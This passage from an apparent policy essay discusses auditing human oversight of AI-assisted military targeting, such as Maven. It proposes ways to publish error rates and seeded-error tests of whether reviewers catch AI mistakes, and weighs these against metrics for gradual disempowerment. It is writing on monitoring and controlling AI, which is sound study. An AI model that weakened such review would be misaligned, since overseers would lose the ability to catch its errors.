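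Some officers also doubt that oversight designed for small wars suits large ones. David Deptula, a retired US general, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful against an opponent such as China. Most of the tests proposed here would take place in exercises, so they wouldn't slow a campaign. The daily records would add some work, though software could do most of it.

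The case for secrecy is weaker for broad totals, because the Pentagon already publishes some. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Iran. A month later, in a sworn declaration for a lawsuit against xAI, the Pentagon's AI chief said that the company's AI model, Grok, had contributed to Maven's work on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. If the number of targets is safe to publish, a yearly error rate across all targets is probably safe to publish too.

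There are several possible compromises:

- *Aggregated release.* The Pentagon could publish yearly figures for broad groups, such as vehicles, buildings and people. It should also publish the worst group's result, because a good average can hide it.
- *Changes without levels.* If the first year's catch rate counts as 100, a later figure of 75 tells the public that reviewers catch a quarter fewer errors. An enemy still wouldn't know how many they catch.
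- *Delayed release.* Detailed results could become public after two years, when units and software have changed. A bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand already allows delayed notice to Congress of some AI capabilities if immediate disclosure would endanger national security.
- *Cleared outsiders.* A few independent researchers could examine the secret data and publish their conclusions after a security check. The military should be able to remove operational details but not the findings.

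Delaying the results is a poor compromise if the delay applies to everyone, because a fault could kill people for two years before anyone outside the unit heard of it. Inspectors and the relevant committees should therefore get the results at once, even if the public has to wait.

### What targeting metrics cannot test

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for whole societies. For the economy, they suggest AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. Their political metrics include the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in security forces, and how effectively democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

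Many of these metrics count how much AI does, which could mislead in targeting. A person formally approves each strike, so an auditor who relied on signatures would conclude that AI makes none of the decisions. A seeded-error test measures how often the person's approval makes a difference, and it could also be useful outside armed forces. For example, a parliament could plant a false legal claim in an AI-drafted briefing and see whether anyone noticed before the vote.

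Targeting is also easier to measure than most of society. Kulveit and colleagues note that many of the systems they want to measure lack an external reference point. Investigators can often establish later whether a targeted building was a school, but no comparable fact could settle whether a culture still serves the people who live in it.

Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. A headquarters can partly answer this by checking whether reviewers and software together make fewer errors than the software alone. They also ask at what point the loss of influence becomes critical, which we can't determine for a society by measuring how often reviewers in a targeting cell catch errors.

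Targeting metrics can't test several of the predictions about gradual disempowerment. When a commander cuts review time, reviewers catch fewer errors whether the aim was to keep up with an enemy or to please a superior, so the figures can't show that competition was the cause. An exercise in which a unit works without the software shows that it could do so this year, but not that a government would choose to withdraw the software in a war, or that withdrawal will still be possible in 20 years.

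An exercise also couldn't show whether soldiers would refuse to fire on their own citizens, because everyone would know the order wasn't real. Finding out whether governments treat people worse once they need fewer soldiers and taxpayers would require research on budgets, elections and policing in many countries.
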